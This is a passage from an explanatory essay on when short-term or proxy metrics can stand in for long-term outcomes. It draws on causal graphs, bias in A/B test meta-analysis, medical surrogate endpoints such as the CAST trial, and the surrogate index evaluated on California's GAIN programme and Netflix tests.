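W = 0.4K + 0.8U + N

The effect of minutes on comprehension is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, and we can estimate both factors from ordinary records. Regressing words on minutes gives 0.5, because motivation affects words only through minutes. Regressing comprehension on words and minutes gives 0.4 for words. Among children with the same minutes, words differ only by chance, so children with more words are no more motivated on average, and motivation doesn't distort the comparison.

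These assumptions are strict. A keen child may pay more attention and so learn more words per minute. If each unit of motivation adds 0.3 to K directly, and the noise in K has a variance of 1, the method gives an estimate of about 0.33. The method also misses any benefit of reading that doesn't depend on new words, such as practice at following a plot. For most metrics, it is hard to find an intermediate step that carries the whole effect and isn't affected by the confounder.

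### Learning the graph from data

The methods described so far require the analyst to know the causal graph in advance. Causal discovery tries to learn the graph from data by checking which variables are independent of each other. It can't identify the graph from only two normally distributed variables with linear effects, as the three rival equations for comprehension showed.

With three variables, correlations can show which way some arrows point. Suppose that free evenings and motivation are unrelated, but each correlates with minutes. Minutes cannot cause both, because free evenings and motivation would then correlate with each other. The arrows must point from free evenings and motivation to minutes. This makes minutes a collider, a variable with two arrows pointing into it. Discovery algorithms rely heavily on this pattern.

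Other patterns are consistent with more than one causal direction. Reading might build vocabulary, which builds comprehension; comprehension might build vocabulary, which makes reading more enjoyable; or vocabulary might cause both. In all three cases, reading and comprehension are unrelated among children with the same vocabulary, so an algorithm cannot choose between them. It returns a set of graphs that fit equally well and leaves the direction of some links undetermined. Knowing which variable came first or running an experiment can settle some of these links.

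Hidden confounders are a more serious problem, because many algorithms assume there are none. Given data on free evenings, minutes and comprehension but not on motivation, such an algorithm would wrongly link free evenings directly to comprehension, because of the −0.8 in the equation above. An algorithm can also miss real effects. If reading adds 0.2 to comprehension through practice but subtracts 0.2 through lost sleep, the effects cancel, and an algorithm that looks for dependence will find no link.

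### A causal graph of well-being

Varidel, An and colleagues (2025) used causal discovery in *Causal AI Recommendation System for Digital Mental Health* to work out which part of a person's life a mental-health app should try to improve. Their data came from Innowell Fitness, an app for Australian adults in work or at university. Users answer questions about seven domains: psychological distress, personal functioning (how they are doing at work or in study), social support, sleep, physical activity, nutrition, and alcohol and other substance use. The app grades each domain as poor, fair or healthy. Of 5,933 users between September 2021 and September 2023, the study included 619 who answered again between one week and six months later, typically after about eight weeks.

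The researchers sampled many graphs, favouring those that explained the answers better. They ruled out in advance only arrows that ran backwards in time. For each graph, they simulated an ideal intervention that made one domain healthy at follow-up, then let the change spread to the other domains. They scored each domain 0 for poor, 0.75 for fair and 1 for healthy, added the seven scores, and averaged the totals over the graphs.

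In the first questionnaire, the direction of most links was uncertain. Distress affected functioning in 64 per cent of the sampled graphs, and functioning affected distress in the other 36 per cent. In the second questionnaire, distress affected functioning in 86 per cent of graphs, sleep in 88 per cent and social support in 92 per cent. The earlier answers help show the direction of links because they supply colliders, which are variables where two arrows meet. For example, a person's earlier sleep affects their later sleep, and if later distress affects it too, later sleep is a collider.

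Moving a single domain from poor to healthy adds 1 to the total score. Only an intervention on distress could raise the total by more than that, because only distress had large effects on other domains. For a user who scored poor on functioning, distress and social support but better on the other domains, the expected total was 5.16 after treating distress, 4.73 after treating functioning and 4.64 after treating social support. Across all starting points, functioning was the best target for 30 per cent of users, distress for 29 per cent and social support for 18 per cent. These shares differed only slightly depending on whether "fair" was scored as 0.5 or 1.

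Some of the recommendations had little to do with effects between domains. The most common starting point was being healthy in every domain, and the best target for these users was social support, because it often gets worse again on its own.

Varidel and colleagues acknowledge that a missing confounder could make both the graphs and the recommendations wrong. For example, someone who loses a job between the two questionnaires may become distressed and sleep badly, even if neither problem causes the other. Averaging over many graphs does not solve this, because they all leave out the job loss. The method also excludes feedback loops within a questionnaire, although distress and poor sleep may well worsen each other. The researchers also think their sample was probably too small to reveal every effect.

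The study simulated the benefits of its recommendations without testing them on users. Its ideal intervention also doesn't distinguish between different actions that change the same metric. Therapy, a holiday or a decision to answer more cheerfully could each turn a distress score from poor to healthy. These would presumably affect sleep and work very differently, but the model estimates the same effects for all three.

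### Learning from many past experiments

Technology companies often have better evidence because they run A/B tests, which are randomised experiments that compare versions of a product. A firm with hundreds of past tests can plot each test's estimated effect on the outcome against its estimated effect on the metric. The slope of the line through the points estimates how much the outcome changes when the metric does. Peysakhovich and Eckles show that, when the test groups are of equal size, this is equivalent to two-stage least squares with every group as an instrument. Firms can do this using only the group averages, which they already store.

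Unfortunately, the slope is biased, and running more tests of the same size doesn't help. Suppose that the reading app runs many tests, each on new children. Chance will make one group in each test slightly more motivated than the other. That group will read more and understand more even if the change under test does nothing. Since the errors in both estimates come from the same children, they follow the ordinary regression slope of 0.6. The true effects follow the causal slope of 0.2, assuming for now that every change works only through reading time. If m is a test's true effect on minutes and e is the chance error, then:

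estimated effect on M = m + e

estimated effect on W = 0.2m + 0.6e + unrelated noise

The true effects and the errors are independent, so the slope across many tests is

(0.2 × Var(m) + 0.6 × Var(e)) / (Var(m) + Var(e)) = 0.2λ + 0.6(1 − λ)

where λ is the share of the variance in the estimated metric effects that is real. If λ = 0.5, the slope is 0.4, twice the true effect. If λ = 0, because none of the changes did anything, the slope is 0.6 and the experiments have taught the firm nothing that it couldn't have learned from ordinary records.

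Larger tests do help. The variance of M among children is 2, so a test with n children in each group has an error variance of 4/n. If the true effects have a variance of 0.0004 (a standard deviation of 0.02), then 10,000 children per group gives λ = 0.5 and a slope of 0.4. With 90,000 per group, λ is 0.9 and the slope falls to 0.24. Running a thousand tests of the smaller size would only make the estimate of 0.4 more precise.

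The bias can reverse the sign of the estimated effect. *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments* (Bibaut, Chou and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which people who click more also buy more, but changes that make a page more like clickbait raise clicks and reduce purchases. In small tests, the positive correlation across people can outweigh the negative relationship between the true effects on clicks and purchases.

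### Removing the noise

One remedy, used by Peysakhovich and Eckles, is to keep only the tests whose effect on the metric is unlikely to be due to chance. This raises λ among the remaining tests. To choose the cutoff, they split the users in every test into two halves. They estimate the slope and predict outcomes from one half, then check the predictions against the other half, which has its own chance differences in motivation. In simulations based on 798 test groups from Facebook, with causal effects they set themselves, this method beat ordinary two-stage least squares. Some bias can remain, because even strong tests contain some noise.

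Bibaut and colleagues, most of them at Netflix, instead estimate the noise and subtract it. A firm can measure very accurately how two metrics vary together among its users, and this determines how the errors vary together in a test of a given size. In the reading app with 10,000 children per group, the calculation is:

| | Observed across tests | Due to chance | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of estimated effects on M | 0.0008 | 0.0004 | 0.0004 |
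| Covariance of estimated effects on M and W | 0.00032 | 0.00024 | 0.00008 |

The observed figures give a slope of 0.4. The remainders give 0.00008 / 0.0004 = 0.2, the true effect.

Subtraction assumes that the noise has the same pattern in every test. If that assumption is doubtful, a jackknife can be used instead. It pairs each user's result with the average effect among all the other users in the same test, so that no user's noise enters both halves of a pair. The jackknife is slower than subtraction because it needs data on individual users. A third correction, a version of limited information maximum likelihood from econometrics, rescales the plot until the noise is equally large in every direction, then fits the line with the smallest perpendicular distances to the points. In simulations, it was more precise than subtraction when changes affected the outcome only through the metric,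 but it became badly biased when some changes also affected the outcome directly.

Bibaut and colleagues tested subtraction on 96 comparisons from Netflix experiments, using one short-term and one long-term metric. When they cut each experiment down to one million users, the uncorrected slope was about 50 per cent steeper than with 15 million. Subtraction reduced the typical bias in the covariance by about 63 per cent. They measured that bias against the corrected covariance from the full experiments, so the test shows that the method gives similar answers with less data, but doesn't compare those answers with a known true effect.

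Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, separate noise from true effects with a hierarchical model. The model treats the true effects in each test as draws from one common distribution and the estimates as those true effects plus noise of a known size. Fitting it to all the past tests at once recovers how the true effects vary together. The researchers then look for the metric whose estimated effect best tracks the true effect on the long-term outcome. They define a metric's quality as the correlation between those two quantities, which in the notation used here is

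quality = (correlation between true effects on metric and outcome) × √λ

Since λ rises with the size of the test, the best metric also depends on the size. Suppose metric A has a true correlation of 0.9 with the outcome but is so noisy that λ is 0.1, while metric B has a true correlation of 0.5 and λ is 0.8. In this test B is better, with a quality of 0.45 against A's 0.28. In a test 100 times as large, A is better, with a quality of 0.86 against B's 0.50.

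They applied this to 307 tests from an industrial recommendation system, combining three short-term metrics with weights that varied with the size of the test. On tests not used for fitting, the combination's quality was 0.30, compared with 0.28 for one built with an earlier method. It also scored slightly higher, 0.67 against 0.61, on a measure that rises when the short-term metric and the long-term outcome lead to the same verdict and falls when they lead to opposite ones. These gains are modest, and the long-term verdicts were based on noisy estimates of the long-term effect.

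Shared noise also undermines a recent proposal for scoring metrics. *PROXIMA* (Amudala, 2026) combines three measures into one reliability score: how well the estimated effects on the metric and the outcome correlate across tests (weight 0.6), how often the two effects have the same sign (0.2), and how rarely the metric's effect in a segment of users contradicts the overall effect on the outcome (0.2). Looking at segments is sensible, because a metric can work for new users and mislead about old ones. Amudala reports that, over 80 simulated tests, decisions based on the best metrics agreed with decisions based on the outcome 98.4 per cent of the time.

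But 50 of those tests were random slices of a single advertising trial. Every slice had the same treatment, so the estimated effects differed only by chance, and their correlation of 0.42 corresponds to λ = 0. The outcome improved in all 50 slices and in 29 of the other 30 tests, which used data from a video platform. A rule that launched every change without looking at any metric would therefore have done as well as the best metrics. Amudala accepts that simulated tests do not capture the variety of real ones.

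### When past changes worked in different ways

Removing the noise leaves the problem that different actions move a metric in different ways. Suppose that three-quarters of the app's past tests were of reminders, with a slope of 0.2, and the rest were of better books, with a slope of 1.0. If both kinds of change moved minutes by similar amounts, the slope across all the tests is

0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 1.0 = 0.4

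This is the same figure that noise produced earlier, but no statistical correction will remove it here because it correctly describes the average past change. It would fairly forecast the effect of a new change picked at random from the same mixture, but it would be wrong for any particular reminder or book.

Bibaut and colleagues allow some direct effects on the outcome, if these are unrelated to the effects on the metric. For example, some reminders might include a useful tip and others a distracting one. If this is unrelated to how much the reminders increase reading, the direct effects average out, and both subtraction and the jackknife still recover 0.2. The books violate this condition because those that raise motivation most will also raise minutes and comprehension most. Tripuraneni and colleagues assume that future tests resemble past ones and make no assumption about causal routes.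 They recognise that this approach does not suit every application.

A steep slope also doesn't show that the metric causes the outcome. If every past change raised the app's quiz scores by improving comprehension, the slope across tests would be 1, even though the scores have no effect on comprehension. A change that leaked the questions would raise scores without improving comprehension. A firm can use the slope to judge new changes that work like past ones, but for other kinds of change, it needs to know how the change works before relying on the slope.

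### Using the slope to make decisions

Firms mostly want these estimates to decide which version of a product to launch. One way to judge a metric is to estimate how much the outcome would have improved if the firm had used the metric to pick the winner of every past test. The obvious calculation overestimates the improvement, because the winning version often wins partly by chance, and noise shared by the metric and the outcome makes its effect on the outcome look better too. In *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments*, Chou, Gray and colleagues (2025) avoid this by splitting the users in each test, using one part to choose the winner and the rest to measure its effect on the outcome.

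A study of 123 past tests at Netflix compared the existing metric with a new one, and with a rule that picked the version that did best on the new metric so long as either metric showed a significant gain. The obvious calculation put the either-metric rule far ahead of the new metric alone, but after the data were split, the two looked about equally good. The either-metric rule would have increased the total gain in the outcome by an estimated 33 per cent over existing practice. The evidence for this was only suggestive, with p-values between 0.07 and 0.09 against the usual threshold of 0.05, but the rule was easy to introduce and Netflix adopted it.

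Sometimes a test measures the outcome as well as the metric, but too imprecisely to decide on the outcome alone. Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, recommends deciding by a weighted average of the two estimated effects, with more weight on the outcome as the test gets larger. He calculated the weights for a Netflix programme with 15 tests and 50 treatment groups, where the metric was clicks and the outcome was plays. With fewer than about 2 million users per group, all the weight went on clicks. With 5 million, the weights were 52 per cent on clicks and 48 per cent on plays, and with 25 million, about 90 per cent of the weight was on plays.

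Noise bias was small in this programme. The spread of the estimated effects on clicks was about 12 times their typical error, so chance accounted for less than 1 per cent of their variance and λ was above 0.99. A firm can check this before choosing a correction.

Chou also simulated changes that had no effect on the outcome. Under a launch rule based only on the metric, larger tests made these changes more likely to launch, unless true effects on the metric and the outcome were perfectly correlated. This happened because larger tests can detect smaller effects on the metric, including those of changes that don't affect the outcome.

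## When can an early measure stand in for a later outcome?

Medical researchers have worked on this question for longer than technology companies have. A trial of a heart drug may need thousands of patients and several years to show whether the drug saves lives, while a blood test or a heart tracing gives a result within weeks. Researchers therefore often judge a treatment by a surrogate, an early or cheap measure used in place of an outcome that comes later or is more expensive to measure. One trial in the late 1980s showed that relying on a surrogate can go badly wrong.

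### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

People who survive a heart attack often have extra heartbeats that start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. Doctors knew that survivors with many extra beats were more likely to die suddenly, usually because the ventricles had developed a fast or chaotic rhythm. They also had drugs that suppressed the extra beats, so it seemed that these drugs would prevent sudden deaths. Researchers tested this in the 1970s and 1980s, but their studies were too small to be conclusive, according to Wiki Journal Club.

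The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) was meant to settle the question. Veeva's register entry, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, describes a plan to randomise 4,400 patients at 27 centres to placebo, encainide, flecainide or moricizine, starting in June 1987. The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010) gives the entry rules. Patients had to have survived a heart attack between six days and two years earlier, have at least six extra heartbeats an hour, and have mild symptoms or none. If the heart attack was more than 90 days old, they also needed to have a weakened heart.

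Before randomisation, every patient tried the drugs openly. 2 Minute Medicine's *The CAST trial* explains that only those whose arrhythmia fell by 80 to 90 per cent on at least one drug went on to the main trial. The researchers therefore already knew that a drug improved the surrogate in each of these patients, which made the trial a very favourable test of the theory.

In April 1989 the researchers stopped giving encainide and flecainide because too many patients on them were dying. *Mortality and morbidity in patients receiving encainide, flecainide, or placebo* (1991) gives the final figures for both drugs, after an average follow-up of ten months.

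| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

That is about one extra death for every 21 patients who took one of the drugs. Most of the extra deaths came from arrhythmia, which the drugs were supposed to prevent. Fainting, heart failure, repeat heart attacks and other non-fatal problems were equally common in both groups, so a trial that counted only those would have missed the harm too. In *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial*, Pratt and Moye found the early results especially surprising because these patients had only a moderate risk of dying from arrhythmia.

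The trial continued with moricizine alone. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) reports that the researchers changed the entry rules to recruit patients more likely to have serious arrhythmias, who presumably had more to gain. In August 1991, they again stopped early because of excess deaths.

The 1991 report could not explain how the drugs killed people. They may have disturbed the heart's rhythm in a way the count of extra beats didn't capture. The extra beats may also have been mostly a sign of a damaged heart, and removing them would not repair the damage. Either explanation would make the count a poor guide to whether a drug saves lives, even though it predicted quite well which untreated patients would die.

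### Prentice's criterion

The statistician Ross Prentice published a stricter definition of a surrogate in the year the first two drugs were stopped. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, required that a test for any effect of the treatment on the surrogate should also be a valid test for an effect on the true outcome. To make this checkable, he proposed two conditions. The surrogate must predict the outcome, and once we know a patient's surrogate readings, knowing the treatment must tell us nothing more about the patient's risk:

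risk of the outcome, given surrogate and treatment = risk of the outcome, given surrogate alone

The count of extra beats met the first condition but failed the second. If patients with the same count had faced the same risk with or without the drugs, then the drugs, which lowered the count, could have raised the death rate only if having fewer extra beats were more dangerous. Among untreated patients, those with fewer extra beats had a lower risk of death.

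By this definition, a measure is a surrogate only for particular treatments. Prentice's example is blood pressure, which may be a good surrogate for heart disease when comparing drugs that lower blood pressure, but is unlikely to be one when comparing drugs that lower cholesterol. Similarly, smoking records might be adequate for comparing educational programmes that aim to prevent lung cancer, but they would be useless for evaluating a pill that prevents the disease in people who keep smoking.

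The second condition is hard to meet even with a sensible surrogate. Prentice considers using the number of advanced breast cancers, instead of deaths, to compare screening programmes. The definition of "advanced" has to be broad enough that women without an advanced cancer have almost no risk of dying from the disease, but narrow enough that screened and unscreened women with an advanced cancer die at the same rate. A broad definition would include many smaller tumours, and screening might well lead to earlier and better treatment of those.

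### Comparing patients with the same reading

Checking Prentice's second condition by comparing treated and untreated patients who have the same surrogate reading can mislead. The treatment may have changed the reading, so treated patients may differ in other ways from untreated patients with the same reading.

Suppose half the patients in a trial are robust and half are frail, and nobody records which are which. Robust patients have a good reading with or without the drug, but frail patients have one only if they take it. The drug has no effect on survival, which is 90 per cent for robust patients and 50 per cent for frail ones.

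| | Survival with a good reading | Survival with a poor reading | Survival overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | 70% (robust and frail) | no such patients | 70% |
| Placebo | 90% (robust only) | 50% (frail only) | 70% |

The overall comparison correctly shows that the drug makes no difference. Among patients with a good reading, however, the drug seems to reduce survival by 20 percentage points. The reading is a collider, since both the drug and frailty affect it. Comparing patients with good readings therefore means comparing a mix of robust and frail patients on the drug with robust patients on the placebo.

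The opposite mistake is to accept a reading that meets both of Prentice's conditions even though improving it helps nobody. Suppose the drug raises the survival of frail patients from 50 to 90 per cent by a route that has nothing to do with the reading. Patients with a good reading then have 90 per cent survival with or without the drug, and the reading still predicts survival among patients on the placebo, so both conditions hold. A second drug that only improved the reading would seem likely to raise survival from 70 to 90 per cent but would leave it at 70. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* explains that comparing patients with the same surrogate reading is different from holding the reading fixed by experiment, because the surrogate and the outcome may share causes.

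### Principal surrogacy

In 2002 the statisticians Constantine Frangakis and Donald Rubin proposed a way around this problem. Each patient has two potential readings, one with the treatment and one without it. In the example, robust patients have the pair (good, good) and frail patients have the pair (good, poor). The treatment a patient actually gets doesn't change the pair, so one can group patients by their pairs, much as one groups them by age, and compare treated with untreated patients within each group. Any difference is then an effect of the treatment.

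*Informed decision‐making* describes one of their requirements, causal necessity, which means that the treatment can affect the outcome only in patients whose surrogate it affects. In the second version of the example, the drug changes frail patients' readings and raises their survival by 40 points, but it changes neither the readings nor the survival of robust patients, so the reading meets the requirement. The reading also meets it in the first version, where the drug has no effect on anyone's survival. For a surrogate to be useful, then, the treatment must also benefit patients more where it changes the reading more.

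Researchers never see both readings for the same patient, so a patient on the drug with a good reading could be robust or frail. *Hard, harder, hardest* treats this as part of the inherent difficulty of finding surrogates. Researchers have to estimate the missing reading from other information, and the result depends on their assumptions. Some vaccine trials are easier because unvaccinated people who have never been exposed to an infection will have no antibodies against it, so researchers know one of the two readings in advance.

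Even a perfect principal surrogate may not cause the outcome. In the second version of the example, the reading would correctly predict who benefits from this drug and from others that work the same way. But it would be a poor basis for paying a hospital, because the hospital could improve the reading without helping the patient.

### The surrogate paradox

Even if a treatment improves a surrogate and a better surrogate improves the outcome, the treatment can still make the outcome worse. Chen, Geng and Jia (2007) named this the surrogate paradox in *Criteria for surrogate end points* and showed that it can occur even when a surrogate meets Prentice's criterion or the principal surrogate criterion. In *Surrogate measures and consistent surrogates*, VanderWeele (2013) uses a slightly wider definition, in which the surrogate and the outcome need only be positively correlated, and describes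 three ways the paradox can happen.

The treatment may also harm the outcome through a route that bypasses the surrogate. For example, a drug might raise the surrogate by one unit, which adds 0.5 to the outcome, but also have a toxic effect that subtracts 2. The patient would then be 1.5 worse off than without the drug.

The correlation may also come from a confounder. Suppose that in the reading app long sessions cost children so much sleep that reading actually reduces comprehension:

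W = 0.8U − 0.2M + N

Motivated children still read more and understand more. The covariance of minutes and comprehension is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, and dividing it by the variance of minutes, which is 2, gives a regression slope of +0.2. Reminders that add one unit of reading would therefore seem to raise comprehension by 0.2, but would actually lower it by 0.2.

The last way VanderWeele describes for a surrogate to mislead is harder to spot, because it needs neither a side effect nor a confounder. The people whose surrogate the treatment improves may not be the people who benefit from a better surrogate. Here is an invented example with two equal groups of patients.

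| | Effect of treatment on surrogate | Effect of one more unit of surrogate on outcome | Effect of treatment on outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half | +2 | −1 | −2 |
| Second half | −1 | +3 | −3 |
| Average | +0.5 | +1 | −2.5 |

A randomised trial of the treatment would show that it raises the surrogate by 0.5 on average. If researchers could raise everyone's surrogate by one unit, a second trial would show that this improves the outcome by 1 on average. Multiplying these two correct results gives a forecast that the treatment will improve the outcome by 0.5, but the treatment makes every patient worse off and lowers the average outcome by 2.5.

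The forecast fails because the average of a product is not the product of the averages. The two differ by the covariance between the effects, which is −3 here, since the treatment raises the surrogate in the patients for whom that is harmful:

0.5 × 1 + (−3) = −2.5

If the treatment moved everyone's surrogate equally, or if the surrogate had the same effect in everyone, the covariance would be zero and the forecast would be correct.

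*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* turns the three routes into questions about any proposed surrogate. Might the treatment harm the outcome directly? Might confounding explain the correlation? Might the treatment change the surrogate in different people from those in whom the surrogate matters? If the answer each time is "probably not", one can be more confident in the surrogate, though this is a judgement and not a test. Before CAST, most doctors would presumably have answered "probably not" to all three questions.

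### How surrogates have done in cancer

The usual way to validate a surrogate is to collect many randomised trials that measured both the surrogate and the outcome, and check whether treatments with larger effects on the surrogate also had larger effects on the outcome. Technology firms do something similar with their past A/B tests. Cancer researchers have used this method on trials most often. Their trials commonly measure progression-free survival, the time until the cancer grows or the patient dies, because researchers can measure it sooner than overall survival.

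Vinay Prasad and colleagues gathered such analyses in *The Strength of Association Between Surrogate End Points and Overall Survival in Oncology* (2015) and found 65 correlations between effects on a surrogate and effects on survival. Of these, 34 were weak (0.7 or less), 16 were medium and 15 were strong (at least 0.85). Even at 0.7, the surrogate accounts for only about half of the variation in survival effects. Some of the correlations may understate how well the surrogate tracks survival, because chance errors in the estimated survival effects lower the correlation, and patients on the placebo often switch to the new drug once their cancer has grown, which hides a real benefit. But a regulator who has only the surrogate result still can't tell how much longer patients will live.

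The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved bevacizumab for advanced breast cancer in 2008, after a trial in which it nearly doubled the typical progression-free survival. Later trials found smaller delays in progression and no clear gain in overall survival, and the agency withdrew that approval in 2011.

### Regulators and the dispute over amyloid

The FDA's treatment of a surrogate depends on the evidence behind it. A well-validated surrogate, such as blood pressure, can support an ordinary approval. For serious diseases, one that is only reasonably likely to predict a benefit can support an accelerated approval, but the company then has to run a further trial to confirm the benefit. Since December 2022 the agency has been able to require that this trial be under way before it approves the drug, and in January 2025 it published draft guidance on what "under way" means. In August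 2025 another draft asked companies to assess overall survival in randomised cancer trials even when they judge the drug's effectiveness by a different measure. The main purpose is to detect harm, which CAST would have missed if it had measured only abnormal heartbeats.

There has been fierce argument recently about drugs that remove amyloid plaques in Alzheimer's disease. In June 2021 the FDA gave accelerated approval to one of them, aducanumab, because it cleared amyloid. Biogen, its maker, had run two large trials of the same design and stopped both early because they looked likely to fail at an interim analysis. A later analysis with more data found slower decline at the high dose in one trial and no benefit in the other, although the drug had reduced amyloid in both. The FDA's outside advisers had voted against the drug, and three of them resigned after the approval. Biogen gave up on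 aducanumab in 2024.

Lecanemab, a similar drug, has better evidence. In a trial of about 1,800 people with early Alzheimer's disease, it removed much of the amyloid. After 18 months, patients on the drug had worsened by 1.21 points on an 18-point scale, compared with 1.66 points for those on the placebo. The FDA gave it full approval in 2023. The European Medicines Agency's expert committee first advised against it, then recommended it for a narrower group of patients, and the European Commission authorised it in April 2025. Two months later, the body that assesses treatments for England's health service issued draft guidance against paying for it, because the benefit was too small for the cost.

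Supporters of the amyloid theory point out that the drugs that clear amyloid most thoroughly are the ones that have slowed decline. Critics reply that several earlier drugs lowered amyloid without helping, and that patients and families might not notice a difference of 0.45 points. Both sides could be largely right. If amyloid is one of several causes by the time symptoms appear, clearing it would help a little. Amyloid removal would then be reasonable evidence that a drug helps somewhat, but poor evidence that it helps enough to justify its cost and its risk of brain swelling and bleeding. The lecanemab trial also cannot prove that removing amyloid caused the benefit, because it randomly assigned the drug, not amyloid levels.

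### The surrogate index

Economists have the same problem with delay. A job-training programme may take a decade to show its full effect on employment, but a government usually has to make funding decisions sooner. In *The Surrogate Index*, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) propose combining several early measures into one forecast of the long-term outcome. Their method needs two datasets.

| | Treatment | Early measures | Long-term outcome |
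|---|---|---|---|
| The experiment | recorded | recorded | missing |
| Older records | missing | recorded | recorded |

Both datasets may also include background characteristics, such as age and past earnings. The calculation has three steps.

1. In the older records, fit a model that predicts the long-term outcome from the early measures and the background characteristics. Its prediction is the surrogate index.

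2. Use the model to calculate the index for everybody in the experiment.

3. Subtract the control group's average index from the treatment group's. If the treatment was randomised, the difference is the estimated long-term effect:

estimated effect = average index with treatment − average index without treatment

Suppose a school wants to know whether smaller classes will lead more children to finish school. In older records, each extra point in mathematics is associated with a 0.4 percentage point higher chance of finishing, and each extra point in reading with a 0.6 percentage point higher chance. If smaller classes raise mathematics scores by 5 points and reading scores by 3, the estimated effect is 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 3 = 3.8 percentage points. The weights come from the older records, not from someone's instinct about how much a point in each subject is worth.

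The estimate is correct under three assumptions. The first is that the experiment assigned the treatment at random, or at least without confounding after adjusting for background characteristics. The second is surrogacy, which is Prentice's condition applied to all the early measures together. The third is comparability, which means that people with the same early measures and background have the same distribution of long-term outcomes in both datasets. Athey and colleagues show that these assumptions, taken together, cannot be refuted using the two datasets alone, because neither dataset records both a person's treatment and their long-term outcome.

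Using several early measures makes surrogacy more plausible. Smaller classes might affect later earnings through mathematics, language and social skills, and an index built on mathematics alone would miss the other two. Similarly, a firm whose older records come from informative advertisements will overrate clickbait if it counts only clicks. Athey and colleagues expect that adding the time people spend on the seller's website would reduce this error.

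### When the assumptions fail

If a treatment works partly through something the early measures don't capture, and nobody in the older records had the treatment, the index misses that part of the effect completely. The missed part can be a benefit or, as in CAST, a harm.

Failures of comparability matter most when the treatment has a large effect on the early measures. Consider a case where each extra point in reading goes with a 0.6 percentage point higher chance of finishing school in the older records, but only a 0.2 point higher chance for the children in the experiment. The estimated effect of a treatment that raises reading by 3 points would be off by 1.2 percentage points, while the estimate for a treatment that leaves reading unchanged would have no error from this source. A gap that is the same for everyone also causes no error. If all the children in the experiment are 5 percentage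 points less likely to finish school than similar children in the older records, the gap cancels out when the control group's average is subtracted from the treatment group's.

Confounding breaks the method even when the whole effect passes through the early measures. In the original reading app, an index based only on minutes is the old regression line, which predicts three times the true effect of the reminders. Surrogacy fails because, among children who read for the same number of minutes, those who needed a reminder to do so are less motivated on average. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that such confounding leads to overestimates and can produce the surrogate paradox on a platform, where short-term engagement rises while long-term retention falls. It addresses the problem by using past experiments as instruments.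 *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) develops another method for cases with unobserved confounders.

### The test in California

Athey and colleagues tested the index on GAIN, a programme that helped welfare recipients in California find work in the 1980s. A randomised trial had assigned people in several counties to the programme or to a control group, and researchers had followed them for nine years. Athey and colleagues could therefore hide part of the data and check the forecast against what happened.

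Athey and colleagues used Riverside County as the experiment, with 4,405 people in the programme and 1,040 in the control group, and set aside its long-term results. For the older records, they used 13,725 people from Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego and ignored who had been in the programme there. The early measures were employment, earnings and welfare payments in the first few quarters. The outcome was the average employment rate over all 36 quarters, which the programme had raised by 6.4 percentage points.

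| Quarters of data | Effect on employment so far (percentage points) | Forecast from the surrogate index (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |

Assuming after six quarters that the effect so far would last gives an estimate of 11.7 points, almost twice the true figure. The index gave a lower estimate, 6.1 points, because early employment only moderately predicted later employment in the other counties. The results for earnings were similar. The programme raised average quarterly earnings by $249, and after six quarters the index forecast was $239, while the effect so far was $327. The index was also more precise, with a standard error (the typical size of chance errors) of 0.6 points for employment, against 1.2 for the full nine-year comparison. This is because the index ignores variation in later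 employment that the early measures don't predict. However, the standard error doesn't account for mistakes in the assumptions.

With the hidden data restored, Athey and colleagues could test those assumptions. Surrogacy looked acceptable from about the fifth quarter: among people with the same early record, being in the programme made no detectable difference to long-term employment. Comparability failed, because after six quarters of data, people in Riverside still had long-term employment about 1.1 points lower than similar people elsewhere, a gap too large to be chance. The forecast was still good, perhaps because much of the gap was the same for both groups and cancelled out.

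Without the assumptions, a government could have learned very little from the data. The possible range for the six-quarter estimate is −18.6 to +12.4 points without surrogacy, and −7.6 to +19.4 without comparability. The test was also fairly easy, because the other counties had run versions of the same programme at the same time and the first six quarters made up a sixth of the 36-quarter outcome. Athey and colleagues suggest building a public library of indices that have matched long-term results in several studies, so that researchers would not have to rely on the assumptions alone.

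Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023), in *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, ran a broader test on nine long-running randomised trials in development economics. The surrogate estimates were more precise than the direct ones but tended to be too low, as one would expect if the early measures missed some of the ways the treatments helped people.

### The test at Netflix

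Netflix wants to know how a change to its recommendations affects viewers in the long run, but waiting to find out slows down every later experiment. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) used 200 past A/B tests, covering 1,098 new versions, to check whether 14 days of data would have led to the same decisions as 63 days. They used the simplest kind of index, which predicts a measure's 63-day average from its own daily values in the first 14 days.

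The two approaches reached the same statistical conclusion about 95 per cent of the time. Most versions had no detectable effect on either reading, so much of this agreement was about changes that nobody would have launched. (Zhang and colleagues also report that about 86.5 per cent of the index results and 79 per cent of the 63-day results were not significant. These shares would limit agreement to 92.5 per cent, so at least one of the figures must be off.)

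The results for launches are more informative. After two weeks, the index picked 65 per cent of the versions that had a significant benefit at 63 days, which are the ones Netflix would have launched after two months. Of all the versions it picked, 79 per cent had a significant benefit at 63 days, and none was significantly harmful at that point.

Zhang and colleagues argue that shorter tests are worth the missed launches. Netflix would find 65 per cent of the improvements, so it would need about 53 per cent more experiments to make the same gains, but shorter tests could allow up to 300 per cent more. This assumes that the company has enough good ideas to fill the extra tests and that running them costs little.

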